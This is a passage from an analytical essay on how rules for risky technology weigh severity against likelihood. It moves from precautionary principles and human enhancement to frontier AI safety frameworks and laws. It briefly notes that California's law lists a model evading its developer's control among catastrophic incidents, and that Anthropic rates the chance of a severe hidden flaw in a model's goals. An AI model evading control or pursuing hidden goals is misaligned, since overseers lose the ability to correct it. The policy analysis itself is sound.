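The philosophers Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur offer another defence, which builds on Feinberg's rule that a graver harm needs less probability to justify a restriction. They conclude that the probability of a very grave harm becomes almost irrelevant, provided that the harm is scientifically plausible. That doesn't follow, because even if a grave harm can justify a restriction at a probability of 1 in a million, it still matters whether the actual probability is 1 in a thousand or 1 in a trillion.

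The weak principle avoids paralysis because it allows for weighing. Douglas doubts that it is coherent, since a government that gives up a benefit could describe the loss as a risk. He also sees no clear reason to give risks more weight than benefits. Even if the principle is right, it can't make the case against enhancement conclusive, because someone who counts every risk double will still favour a drug whose benefits are three times as large as its risks.

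### Gardiner's narrower principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version in 2006 meant to avoid these objections. It uses a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike the strong principle, maximin gives people a way to choose between two dangerous options, unless their worst outcomes are equally bad.

Maximin would be far too cautious if applied everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options and two scenarios. The first option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the second option is worth 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the first scenario has a 99 percent chance, the options' expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, so following maximin means giving up more than half the expected value to avoid a 1 percent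 chance of ending up one unit worse off.

Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can know the likelihoods, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
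- The threats are realistic, so that only credible ones count.

Doping in boxing comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Nobody has measured how much a doped fighter adds to the danger, and fighters as a group gain little if everyone takes the drug. A permanent brain injury is arguably unacceptable, and there is a credible way the drug could cause one. A drug that helps scientists cure diseases doesn't meet the conditions, because people care a great deal about the possible gains and because banning it may itself have an unacceptable outcome.

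Gardiner's principle is therefore much narrower than a rule based on severity alone. He would set likelihood aside only when nobody has a usable estimate of it, and he still requires the threat to be credible, which sets a rough minimum for likelihood. This minimum is hard to state exactly. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a similar principle, says a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable, because plausibility depends on scientific arguments such as an analogy with known cases.

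Greg Bognar objects that the principle is redundant, since people could get the same answers by treating unknown outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value. Suppose allowing a drug might bring either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1,000, while a ban brings neither. With equal chances, allowing the drug has an expected value of about minus 500, so maximising expected value also leads to a ban. Gardiner's conditions limit the principle to cases where the gains are small and the losses huge, so it isn't surprising that the two methods agree.

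Defenders reply that treating unknown chances as equal creates an illusion of control, as if real dangers came with known odds like casino games. They have a point, because the equal chances in Bognar's method are invented. A regulator who uses Gardiner's rule at least admits to not knowing the chances. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a further objection. It challenges Gardiner's claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases, and proposes a handful of precautions used in navigation as a better match.

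### Justice and quantity

After setting aside the precautionary principles, Douglas considers two other arguments that might be conclusive against enhancement. The first is that the harms are a matter of justice and the benefits are not. A government that helps soldiers fight an unjust war contributes to injustice, while one that forgoes some extra productivity arguably wrongs nobody. Many people think justice outranks other considerations, so this difference could decide the case against enhancement without any weighing.

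Douglas answers that enhancement can also prevent or correct injustice. Some drugs may reduce impulsive violence. Now suppose a racist government denied a minority an education, and its successor found that adult classes alone could not make up the loss. Offering a drug that improved learning enough for the classes to work would help to correct the injustice.

Contributing to injustice by accepting enhancement might still be worse than letting injustice continue by rejecting enhancement, but Douglas doubts that rejection is the passive choice. Liberal governments normally accept voluntary activities, and most already accept some enhancements, such as cosmetic surgery, while prohibiting others, such as doping. Either accepting or rejecting enhancement would therefore require a change in policy.

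The remaining argument is that the harms outweigh the benefits. Douglas considers this the most promising one against enhancement, but it can't be obviously true before someone compares the two. It might have been obvious in advance if earlier enhancements such as schools, telephones and computers had clearly done more harm than good.

His conclusion leaves open that harm to others could prove a decisive reason against bioenhancement after the weighing is done. He also considers bioenhancement as a whole, which is bound to have varied benefits that are hard to dismiss. The weighing might be quick for a single drug that does little except help a boxer hurt people.

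### Could a few enhanced people destroy everything?

If any harm is grave enough to justify a restriction however unlikely it is, it is presumably the end of all worthwhile life. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that improving people's intelligence makes this more likely. Savulescu also co-wrote the proposal to permit safe doping in sport.

*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu 2011) restates and defends the argument. It starts from the claim that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Scientific progress gives small groups, and even individuals, the means to kill millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. In a huge population, a few people are bound to be wicked enough to use those means, and one of them might cause what the paper calls "Ultimate Harm", which makes worthwhile life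 on this planet impossible forever. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people urgently need moral enhancement, perhaps through drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and a sense of justice.

They argue that it is easier to harm people than to save them, which seems right. In their example, most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many, because that requires many people to be in danger and the driver to be in a position to help.

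They also argue that even if killing and saving were equally easy, killing someone would do more harm than saving them would do good. Staying alive depends on countless conditions, just as a house of cards depends on all or most of its cards. Removing one condition is enough to kill, but someone who saves a life secures only one of them, so they can't claim credit for all the good years that follow.

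This second argument conflicts with their own definition of benefiting someone, which is making the person better off than they would otherwise have been. By that definition, a lifeguard who rescues a swimmer who then lives another 40 years has given the swimmer as much as a murderer would have taken away by drowning them. The claim that harming is easier than benefiting therefore has to rest on how rarely people get the chance to save lives.

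That is enough for most of what Persson and Savulescu want to show. In terms of the three-factor formula, they mainly describe a rise in the number of people who could make an attempt. Suppose a million people could each cause Ultimate Harm, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 10 percent a year, which is high enough to worry about without a severity-only rule.

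Their 2008 paper at times comes closer to such a rule. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton quotes them as saying that there may be important reasons not to pursue cognitive enhancement even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, because human survival is at stake. They compare pursuing it to entering a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain, which they think would be "almost crazy".

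Fenton describes this as contrary to standard decision theory, but multiplying each amount by its probability gives the same answer. For someone with $100,000, a 1 percent chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $1,000, while a 2 percent chance of winning $5,000 is an expected gain of only $100. The lottery therefore gives no reason to stop judging risks by their expected harm.

### Blocking the means of rescue

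Fenton's own objection to the lottery is that the gains from science are not small. Many people live with diseases, disabilities and failed harvests that further research could relieve, though the gains may look small to those who are already healthy and rich.

Fenton's main reply is that restricting cognitive enhancement could also endanger human survival. Nobody yet knows how to make people much more moral with drugs or genetics, and finding out would take a great deal of science, which cognitive enhancement could speed up. A government that held back cognitive enhancement because of Ultimate Harm might therefore also hold back moral enhancement, the proposed remedy. It could also leave people less able to deal with other threats. For example, Fenton suggests that more capable scientists might find ways to limit climate change. This is a concrete version of Manson and Sunstein's objection,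 with a risk to human survival on both sides.

Persson and Savulescu answer that they never recommended a halt. They had called scientific progress worse only "in one respect". In a later paper they speculated that it has been worse overall since about the middle of the twentieth century, when it gave people the means of Ultimate Harm, and that it remains so as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. They still want science to continue, with some of it directed towards moral enhancement.

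This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves them with little to say about restrictions. If cognitive enhancement raises the chance of disaster and also speeds up the remedy, a government has to estimate both effects before it knows whether to slow enhancement down.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, suggest a way to avoid the problem. Governments would first make cognitive enhancers available, under regulation, only to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once safe and effective moral enhancement existed, members of the public who wanted to enhance their intelligence would have to accept moral enhancement too. The scheme makes harm less likely by reducing the number of enhanced people who might cause it, but it doesn't reduce how much harm one of them could do. It also depends on choosing the researchers well.

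Another reply is that cognitive and moral enhancement can't be separated. John Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, since people need to reason about what is right. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that cognitive enhancement also has a moral component. They say it aims at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than accumulating knowledge. They imagine a man named Derek who memorises sports statistics until he knows more facts than almost anyone, while his relationships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. Derek lacks wisdom, which they regard as both a cognitive good and a moral one. If cognitive enhancement aims partly at wisdom, they conclude, it is less risky than Persson and Savulescu claim.

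Carter and Gordon may be right about what the word "enhancement" ought to mean, but their argument gives a regulator little reassurance. They accept that cognitive enhancement is not sufficient for moral enhancement. A pill that improves memory and concentration would help a poisoner whether or not he became any wiser, and calling it a memory pill instead of an enhancement would not change the danger.

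### When the estimate is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen

Opponents of a severity-only rule say that a regulator should look at how unlikely a disaster is, but very small estimates have a peculiar weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a 1 in a billion chance of disaster has really calculated the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on what happens if it isn't:

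P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means the argument is sound, so P(X | A) is the expert's figure. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these gives 1 in a million, so the overall chance is about a thousand times the expert's figure. If the disaster did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the expert had made a mistake.

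It is not pessimistic to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. People get even simple sums wrong when lives depend on them. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

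Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating an unusual kind of matter that converts everything it touches. A safety analysis for a collider in New York put the chance of this below 1 in 500 million a year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. It did contain a mistake, because it relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held up, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

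Ord and colleagues then work out how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If the public would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the overall chance must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They say nobody has much idea what that chance is, and that putting it so low without an argument would be overconfident.

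This is also the weakest part of their own calculation. The table shows the overall chance if the expert estimate is 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Compared with the expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times as high |
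| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million | Twice as high |

Most errors in a safety report don't make the disaster happen. If a physicist has mistyped a number, the Earth is probably as safe as before. So the correction for possible errors can be anything from enormous to trivial, depending on how likely the disaster is if the report is wrong, which someone has to guess. The calculation does show that a regulator shouldn't accept "1 in a billion" without allowing for error, and where further work would help. Adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the chance that the whole case is wrong. The Geneva safety case had three such arguments, with the second and third needed only if the one before failed.

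Some scientists give much smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the Geneva analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were both 1 in a million, the overall chance would be 1 in a trillion, or 10²⁸ times his figure.

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. Ord and colleagues reckon it might raise a 10 percent risk to 10.001 percent. An extra 1 in a million chance of a billion deaths is worth investigating, but the same chance of a house fire isn't. A regulator can therefore safely ignore the correction when considering a steroid or a boxer's stimulant.

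### When tiny chances decide everything

If tiny chances of vast harm count, they may count for too much. Suppose a campaigner tells a regulator that a new vitamin pill will prevent 10²⁰ future people from living worthwhile lives. The regulator thinks there is only a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that she is right. The expected loss is still 100,000 lives, which is more than enough to justify banning the pill. If the regulator becomes more sceptical, the campaigner can offset this by claiming that the pill will affect even more people.

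Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. It affects anyone who multiplies severity by likelihood, and giving extra weight to severity makes it worse. A rule that considers only severity is the most vulnerable, because the campaigner would not need the regulator to give her claim even a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being true.

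Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two expected losses cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but for the vitamin pill to pass, the chances of disaster with and without it must be almost exactly equal. If the regulator thought the pill made disaster more likely by even 1 in 10¹⁶, it would add 10,000 lives to the expected loss.

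*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a big enough possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously. In reply to the objection, it recommends looking at who is raising the concern. It also argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. Both replies seem reasonable, but they only help a regulator who can tell which warnings are credible.

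Another proposal is to treat any probability below some limit as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He reasoned that such a man doesn't worry about dying that day. The mathematician Émile Borel later suggested 1 in a million for everyday life. Under either limit, the harm from the vitamin pill would be too unlikely to justify a restriction.

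Ignoring every risk below a fixed probability would also rule out some sensible precautions. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact is about 1 in a billion, and governments spend large sums assessing that danger. If an impact would kill a billion people, the expected harm is one death a year, which justifies some spending but not an unlimited amount. Under Buffon's limit or Borel's, governments should spend nothing. The Dutch limit for industrial accidents that kill 100 people, 1 in 10 million a year, would be pointless too.

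Like other thresholds, Borel's limit is easy to get around. A 1 in 2 million chance each year falls below it, but the chance over a century exceeds it, so a company could escape the rule by asking for permission one year at a time.

The chance that an estimate is wrong makes the limit even harder to use. Under a limit of 1 in 100 million, a regulator would ignore an expert's estimate of 1 in a billion, but not the 1 in a million that Ord and colleagues derive from it after allowing for error. The regulator should therefore allow for error before applying the limit, but few dangers with a plausible mechanism will then have a probability low enough to ignore. The limit would mostly exclude claims that nobody had any reason to believe, and a regulator could exclude those without a limit by asking for evidence of a mechanism.

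### Fear and probability

Many people find a rule that considers only severity attractive when the harm is frightening. Some psychological evidence suggests that this reaction isn't a good guide, because frightened people pay little attention to likelihood.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The outcome was losing $20 for some participants and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others. When the chance of losing the money rose from 1 to 99 percent, the median payment rose from $1 to $18. For the same increase in the chance of a shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

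If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. The participants offered about $7. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern with a pleasant prospect. Most people chose $50 over a kiss from their favourite film star when they were sure to get their choice, but chose the kiss when the chance of getting either was only 1 percent. Strong feelings of any kind, not only fear, seem to make people less sensitive to probability.

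Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, names this tendency and applies it to law. He distinguishes it from ordinary caution. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900 is paying far more than the expected loss of 90 cents, but may just dislike risk. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, they are neglecting the probability. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser say that people may value removing two dreadful risks almost equally even if one is 20 or more times as likely as the other.

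Sunstein worries that governments will respond to the fear with expensive regulations that achieve little. American law offers some protection against this. In a 1980 US Supreme Court case, the leading opinion required the federal workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating. Significance depended partly on probability, so that agency cannot lawfully regulate on the basis of severity alone.

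The experiments have limits as evidence about regulation. The participants were asked about imaginary shocks and had no reason to think hard about the odds. Sunstein himself says that large differences in probability often do affect behaviour, and that people consider them more when they can see a precaution's drawbacks. In one study he cites, frequent flyers were less willing than other people to pay and queue for a small reduction in the risk of an air disaster. Fear is also unpleasant in itself, so someone who takes the train to avoid an anxious flight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

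Probability neglect weakens one reason for believing in a severity-only rule, which is that a ban feels right however unlikely the harm, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Sunstein accepts that people who can't assign any probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case, which is close to Gardiner's position.

An expert's assurance that the chance of harm is 1 in a billion won't satisfy someone who is too frightened to consider probability, or someone who worries, like Ord and colleagues, that the calculation may be wrong. The two can be hard to tell apart, but one difference is how they respond to further evidence. If three independent teams check the calculation and agree, an undetected error becomes less likely, so the person worried about errors should worry less, while the person neglecting probability will want the same restriction as before.

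## How do AI safety rules combine severity and likelihood?

The rules that companies and governments have written for releasing powerful AI models are more exact about severity than about likelihood. Physicists produced a probability for the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, though it was open to doubt, but an AI company deciding whether to release a model rarely has any such estimate. It may fear that someone will use the model to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, but there is little record of such attacks from which to estimate how often a model would lead to one.

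### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Other industries have long had such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. The Dutch and British limits on industrial accidents are also risk thresholds.

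A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system that triggers safeguards or limits on release. A company might decide that once a model can guide someone with an ordinary science degree through making a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such requests. Many of these thresholds depend on how much the model adds to what users could already do. They don't require anyone to estimate how many people would try to make the weapon.

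Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they limit the harm itself. A capability is only a proxy for harm, so a company that sets capability thresholds may unknowingly allow much more danger from hacking than from biology. If it measures both risks in expected deaths or dollars, it can hold them to the same limit. A company that sets the limit in advance also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

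Nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack. A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes them easy to defend. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no one assessor controls the total.

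One proposal is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, because testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating its risk. A company or regulator would first choose a limit on risk, then map the ways a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit.

Suppose a government will accept at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an attack that kills thousands. Ten groups a year attempt one, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. A model reaches the limit if it raises each group's chance to 11 in 100,000, because an extra 10 in 100,000 for each of ten groups adds up to 1 in 1,000. The capability threshold should therefore be the point where a model makes a group 11 times as likely to succeed. A company can then test each model for that amount of help instead of estimating its whole risk.

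While risk estimates remain poor, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

A risk threshold limits the right thing, but the number is still arbitrary, and other industries disagree on where to set it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country.

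### What the companies count as severe

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Most of those that have published a policy chose capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anterola and colleagues report that it found capability thresholds in nine of them.

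OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it also guards against many lesser harms by other means. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Of these five criteria, only plausibility concerns likelihood, and it resembles Gardiner's condition that a threat must be realistic.

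OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, saying it had this ability.

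OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming, but none seems to have appeared by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document to meet legal requirements but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a rule about expected harm. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues still used that version in their July 2026 comparison. The threshold has no figure for the expected harm or for "severe".

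The phrase also has two possible meanings. It could cover any additional expected harm that adds up to a severe total, in which case a wave of small thefts would count. Or it could cover only the additional expected harm from attacks that are each severe. The mention of high-impact attacks favours the second meaning, under which an attack would have to meet a severity threshold before its severity is multiplied by its likelihood.

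Anthropic sets the highest threshold for harm and gives the fewest figures to define it. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy covers "catastrophic" risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, but explicitly declines to adopt any legal definition with set figures. The nearest it comes to a measure is its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

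The most exact number in Anthropic's policy measures the speed of AI progress. A model can cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research if the pace of AI progress doubles, largely because of that automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the company's example, a year of progress that would have multiplied the effective resources behind a model by nine would instead multiply them by 81. There may be good reasons to worry about progress that fast, but the doubling figure doesn't measure how many people it might hurt or how likely that harm is.

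Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In the May 2025 version, the company wrote that advanced hacking abilities could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 rewrite and has not restored it in any later version. Severity may explain the omission, since few cyberattacks would threaten human existence or do as much damage as a pandemic.

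The omission matters less than it first appears because Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers by capability. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that the law should address catastrophic cyber risk. But the company can rewrite its voluntary policy whenever it likes, and that policy now has no cyber threshold.

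### Where likelihood comes back

Likelihood matters more once a model has crossed a threshold and the company must judge its safeguards. For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls that standard "super vague", and "significantly more likely" is nearly as vague, since it could refer to a relative or an absolute increase. If a model doubles a group's chance of success from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, the relative increase is large but the absolute increase is tiny. Koessler and colleagues recommend using absolute increases, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse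 than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks.

Anthropic also publishes regular reports that it says "quantify risk" from its models. The headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) give ratings in words, such as "very unlikely" for a severe hidden flaw in a model's goals and "low" for the expected harm from known flaws. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents. The change shows that the company responds to evidence, but outsiders can't tell from these labels whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

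### Compared with what?

Whether a model adds risk depends on the baseline it is compared with, and companies have chosen different ones. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021, though its cyber thresholds don't specify a baseline. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Meta's stricter test, in which a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to reach the highest level. A model that only made an attack much easier would not reach it.

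A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as new models are released. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, and each compares its model with those already on the market. Each company would find an increase of only 1 in 1,000, but together the models add about 1 in 100. A company that compared the world with all ten models to the world of 2021 would find the whole increase.

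Comparing a model with its rivals is still useful, because withholding it may prevent very little harm if five similar models are already available to everyone. OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account for this reason. Anthropic does too, but promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's. Anthropic's board must approve the report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It is better to report both the absolute risk and the risk the model adds, because people face the first but the company can remove only the second by itself.

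Koessler and colleagues also point out that if each company allows for the dangerous models it expects its rivals to release, all of them can justify being reckless by pointing to one another. A limit on the companies' combined risk would avoid this. American rocket regulators did something similar when they replaced limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. AI companies would need a regulator to divide such a limit among them.

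### What the laws count

The EU AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It doesn't specify how to combine them, so a regulator could multiply them, give extra weight to severity or use a risk matrix. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act covers "systemic risk", which involves a significant impact on the European market because of a model's reach or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum probability for systemic risk.

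The Act uses a simpler test to find the models that might pose such risks. Developers must take extra precautions with any model trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless they can show that it doesn't belong in the category. Koessler and colleagues call this a compute threshold and think it is useful only as a first filter. Computation is easy to measure, but it is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

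Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025. Under the code, they estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words. When they decide what is acceptable, though, they normally have to sort models into tiers defined by capability, and they can choose whether to add estimates of risk. METR has written templates for companies that sign. In one, the company judges acceptability partly by "the potential scale and probability of harm". In a later one (METR, 2025), the company defines the tiers by what its models can do. Under both the Act and the code, companies set the numbers themselves.

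California's 2025 law SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The definition sets a baseline by excluding harm from information that people could already get in much the same form from a public source other than this kind of AI model.

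Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's wording closely, and it has the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The version they passed in 2025 counted only harm to at least 100 people, but it was stricter with developers because it would have barred them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. A court could have used Hand's formula to decide which risks were unreasonable.

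California's phrase "foreseeable and material" gives much less guidance about likelihood. Britain's criterion for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years. A developer that estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could not tell from California's definition whether that risk was material.

| Rule | How severe the harm must be | Wording on likelihood | Baseline |
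|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Danger must be "plausible" | Tools of 2021 for biological weapons, none given for cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind (cyberattacks) | "Severe scale", no figure | "Additional expected harm", no figure | No generative AI |
| Anthropic | Threats to existence or to global systems | Users not "significantly more likely" to cause it | AI models of 2023 for novel weapons |
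| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the European market, no figure | Probability is part of risk, no figure | None in the definition |
| California and New York | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Public sources other than AI models |

The figures also imply different monetary values for a casualty. If 50 casualties are as serious as $1 billion of damage, as in the legislators' definition, each is equivalent to $20 million. OpenAI's "thousands" of casualties and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply about $100 million each, if both words stand for the same multiple. OpenAI and the legislators may not have intended these values, but anyone calculating expected harm from the definitions would have to choose between them.

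California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't forbid them from releasing a model because the risk is too high. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Legislators have therefore defined how severe a harm must be and left each company to decide what likelihood is too high.

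### Do companies ever state a probability?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. They think companies should express this limit as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

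Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching its best peer on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas they assessed. AI companies can copy risk officers and audit committees from banks, but there is no good estimate for them to copy of how often people will misuse their models.

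Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. The scores also depend on accepting nuclear power as a model for a much younger industry, and Stelling and colleagues concede that low marks may be natural at this stage. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, but the new version still sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so the findings have probably not changed much.

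### Capability in place of likelihood

Most of these rules use a version of separate thresholds, one for the severity of a possible harm and one for a model's capability to contribute to it. The safeguards apply only when both thresholds are met. Capability largely takes the place of likelihood in a calculation of expected harm.

Some rules do include likelihood. Google DeepMind mentions expected harm in its threshold, and the European code calls for probability estimates alongside the tiers. Companies also consider likelihood, in qualitative terms, when they judge their safeguards. Even so, Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave much less attention to how likely it was to do so.

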